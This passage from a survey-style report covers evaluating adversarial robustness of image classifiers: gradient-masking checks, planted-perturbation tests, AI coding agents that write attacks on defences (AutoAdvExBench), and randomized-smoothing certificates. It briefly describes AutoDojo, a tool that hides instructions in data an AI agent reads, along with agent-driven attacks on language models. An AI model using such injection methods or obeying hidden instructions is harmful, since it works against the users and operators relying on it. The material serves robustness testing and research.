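On four of the seven defences, APGD was already about as good as the repaired attack. The remedies made a large difference on the three with noisy or missing gradients, the kind that RobustBench's first two rules are meant to exclude. On k-winners-take-all, two of the signs still appeared after the repairs, correctly suggesting that 9% was too high.

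The last two remedies are the main obstacle to a standard test. "Change the loss" doesn't specify which loss to use, and Pintor and colleagues say neither remedy is easy to automate. They also warn that a stronger attack may exist even if no sign appears. MeanSparse could be such a case, because it blocks only part of the gradient and an unlimited attack would probably succeed. The front end that Boytsov and colleagues trained would be easier to detect, since unlimited attacks on it failed.

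False alarms are another possible problem. Pintor and colleagues also ran APGD on six models with good reputations, five of them from RobustBench. The unlimited attack failed on some of the ten images for every model, and they concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. But Adaptive AutoAttack changed the score by at most 0.03 points on three of the same designs. Perhaps APGD gets stuck only far from the original image, where it doesn't affect a test at 8/255. The small changes don't prove this, because every attack that Adaptive AutoAttack found for these networks was a variant of APGD and might share its weakness.

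### Planting an adversarial perturbation

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test the attack on a problem with a known answer. They alter the defended model so that an adversarial perturbation certainly exists for each image, then see whether the attack finds one. For each image, they

1. draw some random points close to the image and at least one at the full distance $\epsilon$;
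2. run all of them through every layer of the model except the last;
3. train a new last layer that separates the near points from the far ones without a single mistake;
4. run the original attack on the resulting two-class model.

Each far point is now an adversarial perturbation, because the new model classifies it differently from the original image. An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images.

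The three-pixel model that rounds to multiples of 0.1 maps all points within 0.04 of the original image to $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ and leaves the far point $(0.4, 0.6, 0.4)$ unchanged, so a new last layer can easily separate them. PGD still gets a gradient of zero and fails the test, while BPDA passes. If the model rounds to multiples of 0.5 instead, the near and far points become identical, so no last layer can separate them and the test has to skip this image.

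The original attacks failed the test for 11 of 13 published defences. Other researchers had already broken nine of the 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues then broke the other two. On the first of these two, the original attack found a planted perturbation only 4% of the time. The designers had left batch normalisation in training mode, so the model changed during the attack. Freezing it and increasing PGD from 20 to 75 steps gave a perfect test score and lowered the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%. The second defence uses a detector, which the original attack did not target. Attacking both the classifier and the detector lowered robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

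Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack pushed images away from the model's predicted class instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected a misclassification. The test can't detect this error, because the altered model always classifies the original image correctly. In the other, the test was too easy, and random guessing found a planted perturbation for more than 75% of the images.

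The test's difficulty depends on how many near and far points the evaluator draws and where they place the boundary between them. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds, then comparing the attack with random guessing. This leaves a lot to the evaluator's judgement, so a leaderboard would need fixed settings.

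The test works with any type of attack, so in principle it could check evaluations of models that break any of the three rules. It may be hard to apply to DiffPure, because the same image produces different features on every run, and a last layer that separates the points on one run may not separate them on the next. Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for an evaluation to be reliable, because a planted perturbation may be easier to find than a real one. The test also does not measure robust accuracy.

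More recent work hasn't settled whether automatic checks can replace the restrictions. *Auto-ART* (2026) screens models for gradient masking before attacking them, but its main experiment uses ten models from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table, all of which had already passed the admission rules.

### AI agents that write the attack

A language model that can read a defence's code and run programs could design a new attack for each defence, as a human expert does. This could in principle relax all three rules. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how well such agents worked. They narrowed 612,495 papers down to 211 varied defences with public code. After some hours of effort on each, they could run the defences from only 46 papers, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 defences from a course on evaluating robustness, whose teachers had rewritten published defences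 to make the code short and easy to analyse.

The agent gets the defence's code, 1,000 images and a perturbation limit, and has to return altered images. A defence counts as broken if the altered images reduce its accuracy by more than half. The agent works through four tasks: run the model on an image, make the model differentiable, take one gradient step, and extend this to a full PGD attack.

| Attacker | Simplified defences broken (%) | Real defences broken (%) |
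|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75 | 13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79 | 30 |
| Several agents combined | 87 | 37 |

The last two rows come from the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*. The agents did much worse on real code, and a model's results on the simplified defences predicted its results on the real ones poorly. The weak point in a real defence may be among a thousand lines of unrelated code. Sixteen of the real defences used an old version of the TensorFlow library, and no model in the first set of experiments broke any of them, mostly because the models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have.

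Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run, made 22 differentiable, took a useful gradient step on 13 and broke 11. Most of its failures came before it had computed any gradient. It failed on some randomised defences at this stage because it compared its version's outputs with the original's, saw that they didn't match exactly, and didn't realise that its version was correct. In another case, it replaced a non-differentiable step with a made-up gradient unrelated to the defence. When a defence masked its gradients and PGD made no progress, the agent never identified the right fix.

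The success rates can't be expected to reach 100%, because some of the defences may really be robust. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, for example, keeps just over half its accuracy under AutoAttack.

There don't seem to be any published results on these defences for models released in 2026, and the 37% is probably well out of date. Agents have since gone beyond combining known attacks, at least against language models. *Claudini* (2026) gave coding agents more than 30 earlier attack methods and a fixed computing budget, and the agents devised new algorithms that outperformed those methods. In 2021, Yao and colleagues had thought that automated methods could not invent truly new attacks. The risk of contamination has probably grown, since newer models may have been trained on published attacks on the same defences. Contamination mattered little for the 2025 models,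 which did not do significantly better even when given the attack paper.

If agents' attacks were used as a standard test, successes would be easy to verify, because anyone can run the defence on the altered images. Carlini and colleagues have also published logs of the agents' runs in *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*. Failures would be harder to compare. AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every model, so a higher score means at least that the model withstood them better, but an agent may by luck find the key idea for one defence and miss it for another. *AutoAdvExBench* also sets no limit on attempts, running time or computation, and only encourages researchers to report them.

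The results of tests on language-model agents depend heavily on the attacker's effort. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), attacking models succeeded 0–1% of the time when only their first attempt counted and 8.3–19.0% when they had 15 rounds to adapt. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best one alone.

A tool can also be strong in one setting and weak in another. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates attacks that hide instructions in the data an AI agent reads, and adapts them to each defence. These attacks got through four of five defences that had almost completely stopped a fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. *APEX* (2026), which presents a newer defence, tried AutoDojo with a different model but left it out of its tests because AutoDojo did little better than the original attacks. The paper notes that this result applies only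 to the combination it tried.

A leaderboard could fix the agent, its budget and the number of runs, and report how much the results vary. But companies withdraw old models, and scores from two different agents wouldn't be comparable. For now, agents are better suited to RobustBench's column for the best known robust accuracy, which accepts a lower figure from any attack. Cost should not be a serious obstacle, since the language models cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence in the first experiments.

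### Proof instead of attack

With a proof, nobody has to find the best attack. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to turn any classifier $f$ into a new classifier $g$ that comes with a guarantee. The new classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image and returns the class that $f$ is most likely to choose:

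$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\, P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most likely class and $p_B$ that of the second. Then $g$ gives the same answer for every perturbation whose $\ell_2$ norm is below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is $0.5 \times 1.28 \approx 0.64$.

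The noise makes this possible because a small shift of the image changes the distribution of noisy images only slightly. With two classes, a perturbation of length $r$ can lower the top class's probability to no less than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma)$. In the example, a perturbation of length 0.3 leaves that probability at 75% or more. The guarantee ends at length 0.64, where the probability may have fallen to 50%.

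The theorem holds for any $f$, including one that is random, has no gradients or contains an optimisation loop. In this respect, smoothing could relax all three rules at once. However, the certificate applies to $g$, the majority vote of $f$ over noisy copies of the input, and not to $f$ used on its own.

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They run $f$ on 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most likely class, then on 100,000 more to find a lower bound on its probability. They use a confidence level of 99.9%, so each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If the lower bound isn't above one half, the procedure gives no certificate.

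Certifying an image with 100,000 noisy copies took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet on one graphics processor. At that speed, the whole CIFAR-10 test set takes about 42 hours. Shi and colleagues' defence, which has a loop, takes 518 times as long per run as its static model. At that ratio, one CIFAR-10 image would take more than two hours. The number of samples also limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on $p_A$ is about 0.99993, and the procedure can't certify a radius above $3.8\sigma$.

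In everyday use, $g$ needs far fewer samples, but it may then decline to answer. It declined 12% of the time with 100 samples per ImageNet image and 1% of the time with 10,000. An attacker can make $g$ decline more often by bringing the two leading classes close to a tie.

The certificate is least useful for RobustBench's $\ell_\infty$ tables. If every one of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image changes by 8/255, the $\ell_2$ length of the change is $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255 \approx 1.74$, well beyond the certified radius of 0.64. As *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) explains, the certified $\ell_\infty$ radius is the $\ell_2$ radius divided by the square root of the number of values, which here is about 2.9/255. To certify 8/255 with the same noise, $f$ would have to choose the correct class on 99.97% of noisy copies. If it were correct on only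 90%, the noise would need a standard deviation of 1.36, more than the whole range from black to white.

The problem gets worse with larger images. For an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels, even a limit of 4/255 corresponds to an $\ell_2$ length of about 6.1. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, but only 12% at 3.0.

Choosing a different kind of noise doesn't solve this. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine et al., 2020) proves that for a broad class of noise distributions, the largest certifiable $\ell_\infty$ radius shrinks inversely with the square root of the image's dimension, as it does with Gaussian noise. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick et al., 2020) shows that any noise that guarantees a fixed $\ell_\infty$ radius for every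 base classifier must obscure the image once the dimension is high enough.

These results concern certificates that use very little information about $f$, so certificates that use more might avoid these limits. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) proves a similar limit for methods that use only how often $f$ is right under noise, and suggests collecting more information. One method that does so is 100 times slower. A model may also be much more robust than its certificate shows, since the formula assumes the worst classifier that fits the measured probabilities. A model with low certified accuracy can therefore have high robust accuracy, and RobustBench couldn't rank its certified accuracy against the upper bounds that come from attacks.
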